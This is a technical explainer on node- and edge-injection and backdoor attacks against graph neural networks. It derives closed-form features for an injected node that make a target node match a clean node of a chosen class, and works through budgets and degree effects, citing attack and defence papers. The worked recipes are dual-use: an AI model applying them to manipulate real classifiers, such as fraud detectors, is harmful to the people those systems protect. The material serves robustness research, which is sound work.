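# How added nodes and edges steer a graph neural network's prediction for a chosen node

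## Graph neural networks and what an attacker can add to a graph

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which consist of items (nodes) and links between some pairs of them (edges). It computes a vector of numbers for each node, called the node's representation, from the features of the node and its neighbours. A classifier then turns that vector into a prediction. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lists fraud detection in transaction networks and the prediction of user attributes on social media among the uses of GNNs. Both are node classification tasks, in which each node belongs to one of a few classes, the modeller knows the class of some nodes, and the GNN predicts the rest.

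Using information from neighbouring nodes makes GNNs accurate but also exposes them to attack. Attaching a new node or edge to a node changes what the network computes for it, even though the node's own features stay the same. The question is how far such additions can push the prediction towards a class the attacker chooses, and how few are needed.

Most of the research uses citation networks. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) treated each document as a node and each citation as an undirected edge. Each document's features are a bag of words, a long vector with one entry per vocabulary word and nearly all entries zero, and its class is its topic. They trained on only 20 labelled documents per class, which can work because papers mostly cite papers on their own topic. The tendency of connected nodes to have similar features or labels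 is called homophily.

### The graph convolutional layer

Kipf and Welling's model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is the standard GNN and the usual object of attack. Put the features of all nodes into a matrix X, one row per node, and let H stand for the current representations, so that H = X at the start. One layer computes

H' = ReLU(Â H W).

W is a matrix of weights that training adjusts, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Â holds the graph. To build it, take the adjacency matrix A, which has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere, and add a 1 in each diagonal place, so that every node counts as its own neighbour (a self-loop). Then divide the entry for each pair of nodes u and v by √(D_u · D_v), where D is a node's degree with the self-loop included. Before W and ReLU come in, node u therefore receives

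x_u / D_u + the sum over its neighbours v of x_v / √(D_u · D_v).

People often call this an average, though the weights need not add up to one. Kipf and Welling adopted it because an earlier version, which added the self-loops after the normalisation, could make the numbers explode or vanish over several layers. The √D_v matters most to an attacker because it gives a neighbour with few links more weight than a neighbour with many, and a new node with a single link has the lowest degree a connected node can have.

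In a small example, four papers, u, v1, v2 and v3, are joined by the edges u–v1, u–v2 and v2–v3. Each paper has two features: whether it contains the word "neuron" and whether it contains the word "theorem". Papers u and v1 have the features (1, 0), and v2 and v3 have (0, 1). Counting self-loops, the degrees are 3 for u, 2 for v1, 3 for v2 and 2 for v3. So u's own features have weight 1/3, those of v1 have weight 1/√6 ≈ 0.408, and those of v2 have weight 1/√9 = 1/3. Paper v3 has no edge to u, so it adds nothing. The weighted sum of the features is (0.742, 0.333).

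Suppose W subtracts the second number from the first to give a "neural networks" score, and does the reverse to give a "theory" score. The result is (0.408, −0.408), which ReLU turns into (0.408, 0), so paper u scores higher for "neural networks" than for "theory".

A full GCN usually stacks two such layers, with a softmax (a function that turns scores into probabilities) in place of the last ReLU. The second layer brings in v3 through v2. Without the neighbour sum, a GCN is an ordinary neural network, so comparing the two shows how much the sum contributes. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports an accuracy of 56% for an ordinary two-layer network and 80% for a two-layer GCN.

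### Taking out the ReLU

Without the ReLU, the two layers collapse into one product: Â(Â X W₁)W₂ = Â² X W, where W = W₁W₂. With L layers, the product is Â^L X W. This model is the linearised GCN. Its output for a node is a weighted sum of node features, with weights that depend only on the graph. For paper u above, the two-layer weights are 0.389 on u itself, 0.340 on v1, 0.222 on v2 and 0.136 on v3. The influence weight of an attacker's node is its coefficient in this sum.

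The simplification reduces accuracy surprisingly little. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, suspected that most of a GCN's benefit comes from the local averaging, so they trained the linearised version as a model in its own right. It scored 81.0% on the citation network Cora, against 81.4% for the GCN, and 78.9% on PubMed, against 79.0%. On a third network, Citeseer, it scored a point higher than the GCN. It fell well behind more expressive networks on some tasks that classify whole graphs, so the ReLU does help in some cases.

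Attackers like the linearised model because it makes the effect of a change cheap to compute. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, attacked it as a stand-in for the real GCN. The attacker cares about the margin, the score of one class minus that of a rival, and the softmax drops out of that difference. What remains is linear in the features. Switching on feature i at node w changes the margin at u between the target class y and the old class by

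(Â²)_uw · (W_iy − W_i,old),

so the attacker can rank all the features at once, with no search over combinations. Edges are harder, because a new edge alters Â itself, but Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry of Â² in constant time. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) adopts the same model for its speed: once Â²X is in memory, what is left is an ordinary classifier without hidden units.

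Theorists like the linearised model because they can write down exactly what an attack does. Pan and Chen (2026), in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, split the shift in a node's representation into two sums, one for the changed weights and one for the changed features. In the linearised model, an attacker can also solve for the features of a single added node that reproduce a clean node's representation. These results do not necessarily hold for a GCN with ReLUs.

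### Adding nodes and adding edges

Suppose the graph has n nodes and the attacker injects s new ones. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network*, write the result in blocks:

```
A' = | A   Cᵀ |        X' = | X |
     | C   B  |             | F |
```

A and X are the original graph and its features. C, with s rows and n columns, records the links from new nodes to old ones. B records the links among the new nodes, and F holds their features. The attacker chooses C, B and F and leaves A and X unchanged. If the attacker injects a single node w and links it only to the target node u, C is one row with a single 1, and the attack depends almost entirely on the choice of F.

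Experimenters usually restrict that choice. In *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) cap the number of injected nodes and the degree of each, and keep every entry of F between the smallest and largest values in the original feature matrix.

The block A stays the same, but its normalised version changes because the new link raises D_u. In the four-paper example, suppose an attacker links a new paper w, with features (0, 1), to u. D_u is then 4 and D_w is 2. The weight of u on itself drops from 0.333 to 0.25, that of v1 from 0.408 to 0.354 and that of v2 from 0.333 to 0.289, while w enters with 0.354. The sum becomes (0.604, 0.642). The scores are now about −0.04 for neural networks and 0.04 for theory, so the fake paper has changed the prediction for u from neural networks to theory.

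An attacker who can only add edges between existing nodes has less control, because they can choose which node to link to u but not that node's words or existing links. For example, if the attacker links u to v3 instead of w, the features are the same, but v3 already cites v2, so its degree rises to 3 and its weight is only 0.289. The sum is (0.604, 0.577), and u is still classified under neural networks, though only narrowly.

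Zügner and colleagues studied attacks on existing nodes, in which the attacker adds or removes edges and may also flip features. They distinguish the target from the attacker nodes, which the attacker controls, and show that the target need not be one of them. For example, a fraudster can hijack some accounts to change the prediction for another. Chen, Yang and colleagues compared this kind of attack, called modification, with injection, in which the attacker adds new nodes. They proved that, on a fixed linearised GNN, the best injection does at least as much damage as the best modification, with an equal or smaller budget. This is mainly because, for every edge u–v that the modifier adds, the injector can place a new node between u and v, give it features that have the same effect on u, and then improve those features further.

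Injection is also often easier in practice. Dai, Zhao and colleagues give the example of an e-commerce network, where anyone can register new accounts but changing existing records requires hacking a server or someone's account.

### Before training or after it

In an evasion attack, the model is trained on clean data and its weights are fixed before the attacker acts. The attacker changes only the graph that the model receives as input.

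A backdoor attack starts before the model is trained. *Graph Neural Backdoor* (Yang, Li and Li, 2024) describes three steps. First, the attacker picks some training examples, inserts a trigger (here, an injected node or a small subgraph) and changes their labels to the target class. A model trained on these data then learns to associate the trigger with that class. Later, the attacker attaches a trigger to a new node, and the model predicts the target class. In the clean-label variant, the attacker leaves all the training labels unchanged. At test time, a backdoor attack can look just like an evasion attack, with a few extra nodes attached to the target. But the backdoored model has been trained to respond to those nodes, so the attack's success is weaker evidence about what the neighbour sum alone can do.

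Not all papers use these terms this way. Chen, Peng and colleagues call their method a backdoor, but their attacker never retrains the model or alters its weights. The method is an evasion attack with a reusable trigger under the definitions above.

In the transductive setting, the training graph includes the test nodes without their labels. Zügner and colleagues point out that changing a test node then also affects training, so they retrained the model after each attack. In the inductive setting, the test nodes arrive after training, as when new users join a social network, so evasion and backdoor attacks are clearly distinct.

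### What the attacker knows

The strongest attacker has the model's weights and the whole training graph, which researchers call the white-box setting. Chen, Peng and colleagues also consider an attacker who has the weights but no training data, as might happen when the owner publishes the model.

More often the attacker lacks the weights, so they train a surrogate model on available data, design the additions against it, and hope that they also work on the victim model. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, assume an attacker who has the training data but does not know the victim's architecture. They use a two-layer GCN as the surrogate and test the attack on three kinds of GNN. A GCN surrogate remains a common choice. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) uses one for some of its attacks and repeats one of those attacks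 with direct access to the defended model.

Papers use the names for these positions inconsistently. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) uses "gray-box" for an attacker who trains a surrogate on the labelled training data, and Pan and Chen do the same. Chen, Yang and colleagues call much the same attacker "black-box". It is safer to check what the attacker has in each experiment than to rely on the name.

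### Measures and datasets

The experiments often report the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attacked nodes that receive the target class, and clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on nodes that carry no trigger. A backdoor attacker wants clean accuracy to stay unchanged so that nobody notices the attack. Dai, Lin and colleagues hold back 20% of the nodes from training. They attach triggers to half of these to compute the ASR and use the other half to compute clean accuracy. Pan and Chen follow the same protocol.

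ASR and clean accuracy are both hard to interpret without a baseline. PubMed has only three classes, so even a useless attack could show a sizeable ASR unless the experimenter excludes nodes that the model already puts in the target class. A clean accuracy of 45% on Flickr doesn't indicate damage, because the models that Dai, Lin and colleagues trained on the untouched Flickr graph averaged 46%.

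Four datasets carry most of the evidence. Cora, PubMed and OGB-arxiv are citation networks, and Flickr links image captions that share properties.

| Dataset | Classes | Features per node | Edges | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 1,433 | 5,429 | 2,708 |
| PubMed | 3 | 500 | 44,338 | 19,717 |
| Flickr | 7 | 500 | 899,756 | 89,250 |
| OGB-arxiv | 40 | 128 | 1,166,243 | 169,343 |

The Cora feature count comes from Kipf and Welling; the two backdoor papers give 1,443, which is probably a mistake. The edge counts matter more, and they imply that an average paper in Cora has about four neighbours. If an attacker attaches one new node to such a paper, D_u goes from 5 to 6. In a single layer, the new node's features then get weight 1/√12 ≈ 0.29, while the paper's own features get 1/6 ≈ 0.17.

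## How one added node makes a target match a clean node in a linear model

In a linearised GCN, the target node u's representation is a weighted sum, and an attacker who attaches a new node w to u controls one of its terms. If w's features can be any real numbers, the attacker can choose them to make the sum equal any vector. A natural choice is the representation of c, a clean node that the model already assigns to the target class y. The attacker can find the features that give this exact match by solving one linear equation.

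Wang, Luo and colleagues (2020) used the same linearity earlier in *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes*. They linearised the model under attack and derived an approximate closed-form solution for the injected nodes, which made their attack much faster than existing ones. Their goal was to make the model misclassify the target. An exact match is a stronger result because it makes the target's input to the classifier identical to a clean node's.

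### One layer

Suppose w has a single edge, to u. Counting self-loops, w has degree 2, and the degree of u rises from D_u to D_u + 1. After one layer, u receives

h'_u = x_u / (D_u + 1) + the sum over old neighbours v of x_v / √((D_u + 1) · D_v) + x_w / √(2(D_u + 1)).

The coefficient of x_w is the influence weight, 1/√(2(D_u + 1)). Write r_u for the other terms, which are the rest of u's sum, and h_c for the representation of c. Setting h'_u equal to h_c gives

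x_w = √(2(D_u + 1)) · (h_c − r_u).

So the attacker subtracts the rest of u's representation from c's and divides the difference by the influence weight. Each feature has its own equation with one unknown, so Cora gives 1,433 equations, each with exactly one solution.

The attacker has to compute r_u on the post-attack graph, because the new edge lowers the weight of every term already in u's sum. The edge also lowers u's weight in its neighbours' sums, so c should not be one of those neighbours. If it is, the attacker can still match c's pre-attack vector, since the classifier puts that vector in class y.

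As an example, let u have three neighbours, and let all four nodes have degree 4 and features (1, 0). Every weight in u's sum is then 1/4, and its representation is (1, 0). Node c sits in a different part of the graph, where all nodes have features (0, 1) and equal degrees, so its representation is (0, 1). When the attacker attaches w, the degree of u becomes 5. The weight of u on itself is now 1/5 and that of each neighbour is 1/√20 ≈ 0.224, which makes r_u = (0.871, 0). The influence weight of w is 1/√10 ≈ 0.316. Dividing the gap of (−0.871, 1) by it gives

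x_w ≈ (−2.75, 3.16).

The first entry is negative because it has to cancel the 0.871 that u and its old neighbours still contribute to the first feature, of which c has none. All the weights are positive, so only a negative entry can do this. The same is true of every feature that is more common around u than around c. If the features are word counts, no real document has a negative entry, so the result depends on leaving the features unrestricted.

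Chen and colleagues needed much smaller feature values when they replaced an added edge u–v with a new node w between u and v. To copy the edge's one-layer effect on u, they give w the features of v multiplied by √3/√(D_v + 1). Since v has at least one neighbour, this factor is at most 1, and w's features stay within the range of the data. Copying an edge only requires adding a term to u's sum, while copying a clean node's representation also requires cancelling the old neighbours' contributions, which is why it needs the large and negative entries.

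### Two layers

In a two-layer model, the features of w reach u along walks of two steps, where a step may also stay in place by using a self-loop. Only two such walks join u and w. One stays at u, with weight 1/(D_u + 1), and then crosses the edge. The other crosses the edge and then stays at w, with weight 1/2. The influence weight is therefore

1/√(2(D_u + 1)) · (1/(D_u + 1) + 1/2).

In the example this is 0.316 × 0.7 ≈ 0.221, about two thirds of the one-layer value.

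The rest of u's sum now depends on nodes two steps away. Suppose that the neighbours of u have no edges to each other, and that their other neighbours also have degree 4 and features (1, 0). Three amounts then add up in the first feature:

- u passes on its own one-layer sum with weight 1/5, which gives 0.2 × 0.871 ≈ 0.174.
- Each old neighbour has a one-layer sum of 0.974, slightly below 1 because the weight of u in it has dropped. The three together give 3 × 0.224 × 0.974 ≈ 0.653.
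- Some of u's own features travel to w and back, which adds 0.316² = 0.1.

The total is 0.927, so the gap to c is (−0.927, 1), and the attacker needs

x_w ≈ (−4.19, 4.52).

These entries are about one and a half times as large as before. They also grow with the degree of u, as the table shows for a gap of 1 in a single feature.

| Neighbours of u before the attack | Influence weight, one layer | Influence weight, two layers | Entry needed, one layer | Entry needed, two layers |
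|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.408 | 0.340 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.316 | 0.221 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 0.224 | 0.134 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 98 | 0.071 | 0.036 | 14.1 | 27.7 |

The entry grows roughly with the square root of the degree, and for a well-connected node, two layers require an entry almost twice as large as one layer does. The size of x_w is also proportional to the gap, so an attacker can keep the features small by choosing a node c in class y whose representation is already close to r_u.

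With two layers, the attack also affects u's neighbours. The features of w enter each neighbour's representation with weight 0.224 × 0.316 ≈ 0.071. If the wider graph around u is uniform too, each neighbour's representation moves from (1, 0) to about (0.64, 0.32). A classifier that picks the larger of the two numbers would change its prediction for u but not for the neighbours.

### Any number of layers

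For L layers, let Â' be the normalised adjacency matrix of the attacked graph. The representation of u is the sum over all nodes j of (Â'^L)_uj · x_j, so the influence weight of w is the entry (Â'^L)_uw, which Chen and colleagues call the influence score. The match is again

x_w = (h_c − the sum over all other nodes j of (Â'^L)_uj · x_j) / (Â'^L)_uw.

This works whenever the divisor is not zero. Every entry of Â' is zero or positive, so the weights of different walks cannot cancel, and a single walk of L steps from u to w makes the divisor positive. If w is d steps from u and d is no greater than L, a walk can reach w in d steps and use self-loops for the remaining steps. With unrestricted real features, a match is therefore always possible when w is within L steps of u. If w is linked directly to u, the walk that moves to w in the first step and then stays there contributes 1/√(2(D_u + 1))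 divided by 2^(L−1), so the influence weight is at least that large.

The true weight is usually well above this bound. In the example with three layers, the bound is 0.079 and the weight is 0.202. With three or more layers, the weight also depends on the degrees of the old neighbours, because a walk can go from u to one of them and back before it crosses to w.

In the two-layer example, the attacker can still get an exact match by linking w to one of u's neighbours instead of to u. The influence weight falls to 0.071, and the required features grow to about (−13.3, 14.1). If w is attached one step further out, the influence weight is zero, so w's features have no effect on u's representation. The new edge still shifts that representation slightly, because it changes the degree of a node whose features reach u.

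### The published proof

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove the exact match in an appendix to *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks*. They use the proof to explain why their proposed defence, SimGuard, has to keep working after training. Even if the defender removes every trigger from the training data, an attacker can wait until the model is in use and then carry out an evasion attack by attaching nodes that imitate the neighbours of a target-class node.

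For one layer, they use the argument above. They take a clean node that the model correctly puts in the target class, set its weighted sum equal to that of the target node, and solve for the new node's features. The equation contains a slip, though, because the term for the new node uses the target node's raised degree, D_u + 1, while the terms for the target node and its old neighbours keep the old degree, D_u.

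In the example, using the old degrees gives r_u = (1, 0) instead of (0.871, 0), and the solution is x_w ≈ (−3.16, 3.16). A node with those features would give u the representation (−0.129, 1), which is close to c's (0, 1) but not equal to it. Using the new degree throughout corrects the equation. This changes r_u but keeps the coefficient of x_w positive, so a solution still exists.

The two-layer equation has a related problem. Liu and colleagues treat the old neighbours' one-layer sums as unchanged by the attack, although the attack lowers u's weight in each of them. They also omit a factor of √(D_u + 1) from one coefficient of the new node's features. Neither error affects the conclusion, because the correct coefficient is the two-layer influence weight, which is positive for any degree.

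Inconsistent node names make the proof harder to follow than it should be. In the text, the target is u and the new node is v, but in the one-layer equation the target is j and the clean node is i. In the two-layer equation, j is the clean node, and both i and u stand for the target. The claim, as written, is that the representation of v becomes identical to that of v. The text also introduces a node w between u and v, but none of the later equations use it. This node is probably left over from an earlier proof by Chen and colleagues, where w is the injected node, because the new proof follows the wording and first equations of that one.

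Liu and colleagues say they prove the result by induction on the number of layers, but they work out only one and two layers and then assert that the argument extends to n. It does, because the entry (Â'^L)_uw is positive for every L ≥ 1 when w is linked to u. The proof covers only linear layers, and a network with ReLUs needs a separate argument. They also assume a sufficiently capable trigger generator, which amounts to assuming that the attacker can produce whatever features the equation requires.

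They add that their two-layer equation has a set of solutions, because a trigger is usually a small subgraph. This is correct when the attacker injects several nodes, because the nodes share one vector equation, and the attacker can choose all but one of their feature vectors freely and solve for the last. If the attacker injects only one node, the equation has exactly one solution.

### Why retraining the classifier does not help

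The formula for x_w does not contain the weight matrix W, so the attacker can compute the match without the trained weights. They need the features and edges around u, the representation of c, the number of layers and how the model normalises its sums. They also need some reason to think that the model puts c in class y, so a labelled training node of that class is a good candidate for c.

Wu and colleagues point out that computing Â^L X amounts to preprocessing, since it has no trainable parameters and only the classifier applied to the result is trained. If u and c have the same row in the preprocessed matrix, any W gives them the same scores. The same is true of a deep network, a decision tree or any other classifier whose only input is that row.

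Suppose a defender finds out that u was attacked, gives it its true label and retrains the classifier without removing w. The training data now contain u and c as identical inputs with different labels. The new classifier may well change its prediction for u, but it must predict the same class for c, so it can get only one of them right. Other clean nodes of class y are likely to lie near c, and they pull the prediction for both towards y.

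An attacker who knows W could match only the class scores. On Cora, that means matching seven numbers instead of 1,433, which leaves a lot of freedom in choosing x_w. But if the model is retrained, the new weights will generally give u and c different scores, whereas matching the full representation gives them the same scores under any weights.

A similar attack on image classifiers is called feature collision. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) describes an attacker who imperceptibly alters an image from one class until a deep network represents it almost the same way as a chosen test image from another class. The altered image keeps its correct label and goes into the training data. When the owner retrains the network, the decision boundary should rotate to put the altered image in its labelled class, and the test image should end up on the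 same side. Both attacks work by making two inputs indistinguishable to the classifier. The graph attack is easier in one respect, because the attacker can make the target itself match a clean node without changing the training data.

A deep image network learns its representation, and *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022), a survey, points out that updating that representation removes the collision, so the attack fails. A linearised GCN computes its representation directly from the graph and the raw features, so there is nothing in it to retrain.

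The defender can still change the preprocessing, for instance by using a different number of layers. If the attacker has computed x_w ≈ (−2.75, 3.16) for one layer and the defender switches to two, u's representation becomes (0.318, 0.7), which no longer matches c. But the second number is still larger than the first, so a classifier that compares them would make the same mistake as before. The defender could also give the classifier u's own features along with the weighted sum. Those features are still (1, 0), and the attacker cannot change them by adding nodes.

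Image classifiers can similarly ignore relevant information. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) shows that one can change the class-specific content of almost any image arbitrarily without changing the network's activations. That network learned to discard the information, whereas a linearised GCN does so by design, because many different neighbourhoods add up to the same vector.

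### Whether the right label has changed

A GNN uses neighbours because they carry real evidence about a node's class. If a paper gains enough links to theory papers, perhaps it should count as a theory paper, and the model would be correct to change its prediction. The argument so far has assumed instead that the model is wrong about u after the attack.

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, turned this objection into a test. They compare the model with a reference classifier, whose predictions stand in for the true labels. An attacked graph counts as adversarial only if the two predictions matched before the attack and the attack changes the model's prediction but not the reference classifier's. They also define the opposite failure, over-robustness, in which the reference classifier's prediction changes but the model's does not.

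Nobody has a perfect reference for real graphs, so Gosch and colleagues generated synthetic ones. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes share an edge with probability 0.63% if they are in the same class and 0.15% if they are in different classes, which gives roughly the edge counts of Cora. The features come from two overlapping bell curves, and K is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. Because they know how they generated each graph, they can compute the most probable class of any node exactly, and they use this Bayes classifier as the reference. They then added edges from a test node to existing nodes of the other class and counted how often the most probable class changed.

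| K | Bayes accuracy from features alone | Bayes accuracy with the graph | Label changes after 1 edge | After 3 edges | After the node's degree + 2 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.8% | 89.7% | 14.3% | 58.5% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 46.8% | 99.4% |
| 3.0 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 51.7% |
| 5.0 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 9.1% |

When the features carry little information about the label, three edges are enough to change the correct label for about half of the nodes. Many experiments allow an attacker at least three changes, so some of the attacks they count as successful may be cases where the model was right to change its prediction. When the features nearly determine the label, at K = 5.0, the edges hardly affect it.

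Unlike this test, the exact match uses only one new edge, and that edge leads to a fabricated node. In the synthetic graphs, an edge to a node of the other class is 0.63/0.15 = 4.2 times as probable if the test node also belongs to that class, so one extra edge multiplies the odds of that class by about 4.2. A fabricated node cannot raise the odds further, even if its features leave no doubt about its own class, because it is still only one neighbour. In a linearised GCN, by contrast, the effect of w grows in proportion to x_w without limit. By the standard of these synthetic graphs, one injected node would leave the right label unchanged for at least 85% of nodes, and the model would be wrong about them.

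On a real citation network, the obvious reference for a paper's class is the judgment of a person who reads it. A fake paper that links to it does not change its topic, particularly if the fake paper has negative word counts, which no real paper can have. The objection is stronger when an attacker adds many edges to genuine papers of class y, since a careful reader might also count many links to real papers as evidence.

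GNN predictions do not track such evidence very closely in any case. Gosch and colleagues attacked their synthetic nodes with up to as many edge changes as the node had neighbours, linking each to the other-class nodes with the most similar features. At K = 0.5, 30.3% of the robustness they measured for a GCN was over-robustness, meaning that the GCN kept its prediction after the right answer had changed. On Cora-ML, a version of the Cora citation network, it took more than ten such changes to alter a GCN's prediction for the median node with a single neighbour. They deliberately chose a weak attack, and stronger ones need fewer edges. Still, the contrast with the linear model is large, because there one added node with unrestricted features is always enough.

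They also proved that a model can be robust in their sense without losing accuracy. If the Bayes classifier is among the models one can train, it is both the most accurate and the most robust choice for a newly added node. They left open whether common GNNs can represent it.

The idea that a model can be too stable came from work on images. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) took classifiers proven robust to small changes. They found changes within the proven limits that altered the class of the image according to human judges. The classifiers kept their predictions, as the proofs guaranteed, and were therefore wrong.

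Some later work on graph attacks checks directly for changed labels. *AHSG* (2024) presents an attack designed to preserve a node's meaning and tests it with a Bayes reference classifier modelled on that of Gosch and colleagues. The classifier is 92.4% accurate on the clean graph, and of the attacks compared, AHSG changes the classifier's predictions least often.

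## What limits on features and edges change in a linear model

The attacker doesn't need to match a clean node's representation exactly, because the model predicts y whenever y has the highest score, and many other representations achieve that. This matters when injected nodes have to look like real data. The one-layer match in the last section needed the features (−2.75, 3.16), which would be impossible for a document whose features are word counts, since counts can't be negative.

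### A positive margin is enough

Let W_k be the column of W that produces the score for class k, and let a be the influence weight of w. After the attack, u's representation is r_u + a·x_w, where r_u is again the rest of u's sum. The model predicts y if the margin of y over every rival class k is positive, which means that for every k

x_w · (W_y − W_k) > −r_u · (W_y − W_k) / a.

The right-hand side is how far y's score falls below k's without w's features, divided by the influence weight. Cora has seven classes, so the attacker has to satisfy six inequalities in 1,433 unknowns, whereas the exact match required satisfying 1,433 equations.

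In the one-layer example, let the two entries of the representation be the scores of the old class and of y. The single inequality then requires the second entry of x_w to exceed the first by more than 0.871/0.316 ≈ 2.75, so the features (0, 2.8) are enough. A negative entry is no longer needed, because the attacker only has to outweigh the old neighbours' contribution rather than cancel it.

The condition now depends on W, so the attacker needs the weights or a good surrogate, and retraining can undo an attack that succeeds by a small margin. Aiming for a larger margin helps. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, searched for the fewest edge changes that alter a node's prediction, then retrained the models on the attacked graphs of Cora and Citeseer. The retrained models' accuracy on the attacked nodes stayed close to zero. It fell further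 as the attacker required a larger lead in predicted probability, up to 0.20, but the larger lead required more edge changes.

### Which way the representation has to move

Pan and Chen give a formula for the shift that any attack causes in a linear model. Write π_uj for the weight of node j in u's representation before the attack, which is the entry (Â^L)_uj, and π'_uj for its weight afterwards. Their Lemma 1 states that

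Δh_u = Σ_j (π'_uj − π_uj) x_j + Σ_j π'_uj Δx_j.

The first sum covers the changed weights, and the second covers the changed features. The formula also applies to an injected node if we treat it as an existing node with no edges and all-zero features. In the example, the first sum is (−0.129, 0) because the new edge reduces the weights of u and its old neighbours. The second is (0, 0.316) with w's features at (0, 1). If an attacker changes only features, the first sum is zero. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses this case, in which the scores of all nodes shift by Â^L ΔX W.

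Lemma 2 concerns the direction of the shift. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives class k before the attack, and let w̄ be the average of the columns W_k, weighted by these probabilities. If a small shift is to raise the probability of y, then

(W_y − w̄) · Δh_u > 0.

Pan and Chen derive this condition from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of y's probability. The condition is first-order because they drop all higher-order terms, and it is necessary but not sufficient for the attack to work. In the example, one injected node with features (0, 1) moves u by (−0.129, 0.316), and the product in Lemma 2 is positive, at 0.33. The probability of y rises from 27% to 36%, but its margin is still −0.55, so the prediction does not change.

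The restriction to small shifts is unnecessary. The loss is a convex function of the representation, so a shift of any size that fails the condition cannot lower it. A more important restriction is that Lemma 2 describes how an attacker makes the model more confident in y, while the margin inequalities describe when the prediction changes. With three or more classes, y can become the predicted class even as its own probability falls. Suppose the model gives the old class 45%, y 44% and a third class 11%, and the attack lowers the old class's score by 0.05 and raises the third's by 1. Then y leads the old class by 38% to 37%, although the product in Lemma 2 is negative.

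### Features between 0 and 1

Suppose every feature must lie between 0 and 1, as when each feature records whether a word is present. In the example, a single added node then has the most effect with features (0, 1), those of an ordinary paper of class y, and the margin is still −0.55. So the attacker needs more nodes. If each has one edge, to u, the margins are as follows.

| Injected nodes | Old class's score | Score of y | Margin of y |
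|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.871 | 0.316 | −0.555 |
| 2 | 0.779 | 0.577 | −0.202 |
| 3 | 0.710 | 0.802 | 0.092 |

The attack succeeds with three new nodes. Each adds to the score of y and also raises u's degree, which shrinks the old neighbours' contributions. In the two-layer version of the example, the attacker needs six new nodes, because a new node with one link keeps only half of its own features after the first layer and gets the rest of its sum from u.

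In one way, the example makes the attack harder than it is in practice, because only one of its words favours y and real vocabularies have many that do. If an ordinary paper contains two words typical of its class, and each such word adds 1 to the class's score, the old class's score is 1.74 after one injection. A fake paper with six words typical of y contributes 6 × 0.316 ≈ 1.90, so it changes the prediction by itself, with every entry still 0 or 1. This may be why *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) could report, from tests on three datasets, that one node is enough for a targeted evasion attack. Its method optimises the node's features and edges together against a surrogate.

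The inequality implies that, against a single rival class, the attacker should switch on every word feature i for which W_iy is larger than W_i,old. Wang and colleagues derive this rule for a two-layer linearised GCN, ignoring the change in the old nodes' degrees. This approximation is rough for a node with few neighbours, but it affects only the estimated size of the effect, not which features help.

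A fake paper that contains every helpful word would be easy to spot, so two limits apply. It must have as many words as the average real paper, and any two of its words must already occur together in some real paper. The first limit would rule out the fake paper with six words, because real papers in that example average two. The attacker could then gain only by picking the two words with the largest weights.

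With several rivals, a word that helps against one may hurt against another, so choosing the best set of 0s and 1s becomes an integer programme, which Chen, Peng and colleagues solve approximately. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* avoids this search by allowing fractional changes. For binary features, the sum of squared changes equals the number of flipped entries, so one can cap that sum instead of the number of flips. The relaxed problem allows every change the original does and more, so its solution is an upper bound on the harm that flipping features can do in the linearised model.

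*Node Injection Attack Based on Label Propagation Against Graph Neural Network* (2024) uses a simpler rule. It scores features only by their weight for the wanted class y, takes values that occur in real nodes of that class, and picks among the features partly at random so that the injected nodes differ. Because the rule ignores weights for the old class, it could in principle choose a word that adds 2 to the score of y and 3 to the score of the old class, which would make the margin worse.

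### Edges to existing nodes, and the target's degree

An attacker who can only add edges must use existing nodes with the features they already have. Suppose the available papers of class y have features (0, 1) and degree 4, like all the others in the example. Four new edges leave the margin at −0.023, and the fifth raises it to 0.134. The attacker therefore needs five edges, compared with three new nodes that have the same features. This is because an existing paper's degree rises from 4 to 5 when it gains the edge, while a new node with a single link has degree 2. For the same D_u, the new node has √(5/2) ≈ 1.6 times the weight.

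This advantage comes from the GCN's normalisation. In a model that takes a plain average over u and its neighbours, the neighbours' degrees don't matter, and the attacker needs five additions either way to outweigh the four old nodes. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2025) derives the shift for an average over the neighbours alone. If u has d neighbours, an injected node w moves their average by the difference between x_w and that average, divided by d + 1. If features lie between 0 and 1, one node can therefore move each entry of the average by at most 1/(d + 1), so a target with more neighbours is harder to attack.

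For the GCN, the dependence on degree has two parts. Let D_u be the target's degree before the attack, and let the old nodes have features (1, 0). After one layer, s new nodes with features (0, 1) succeed when

s/√2 > (the sum over old neighbours v of 1/√D_v) + 1/√(D_u + s).

For edges to existing papers of degree 4, the left-hand side is s/√5. The sum on the right grows with the number of neighbours, but each neighbour adds less if it has many links of its own.

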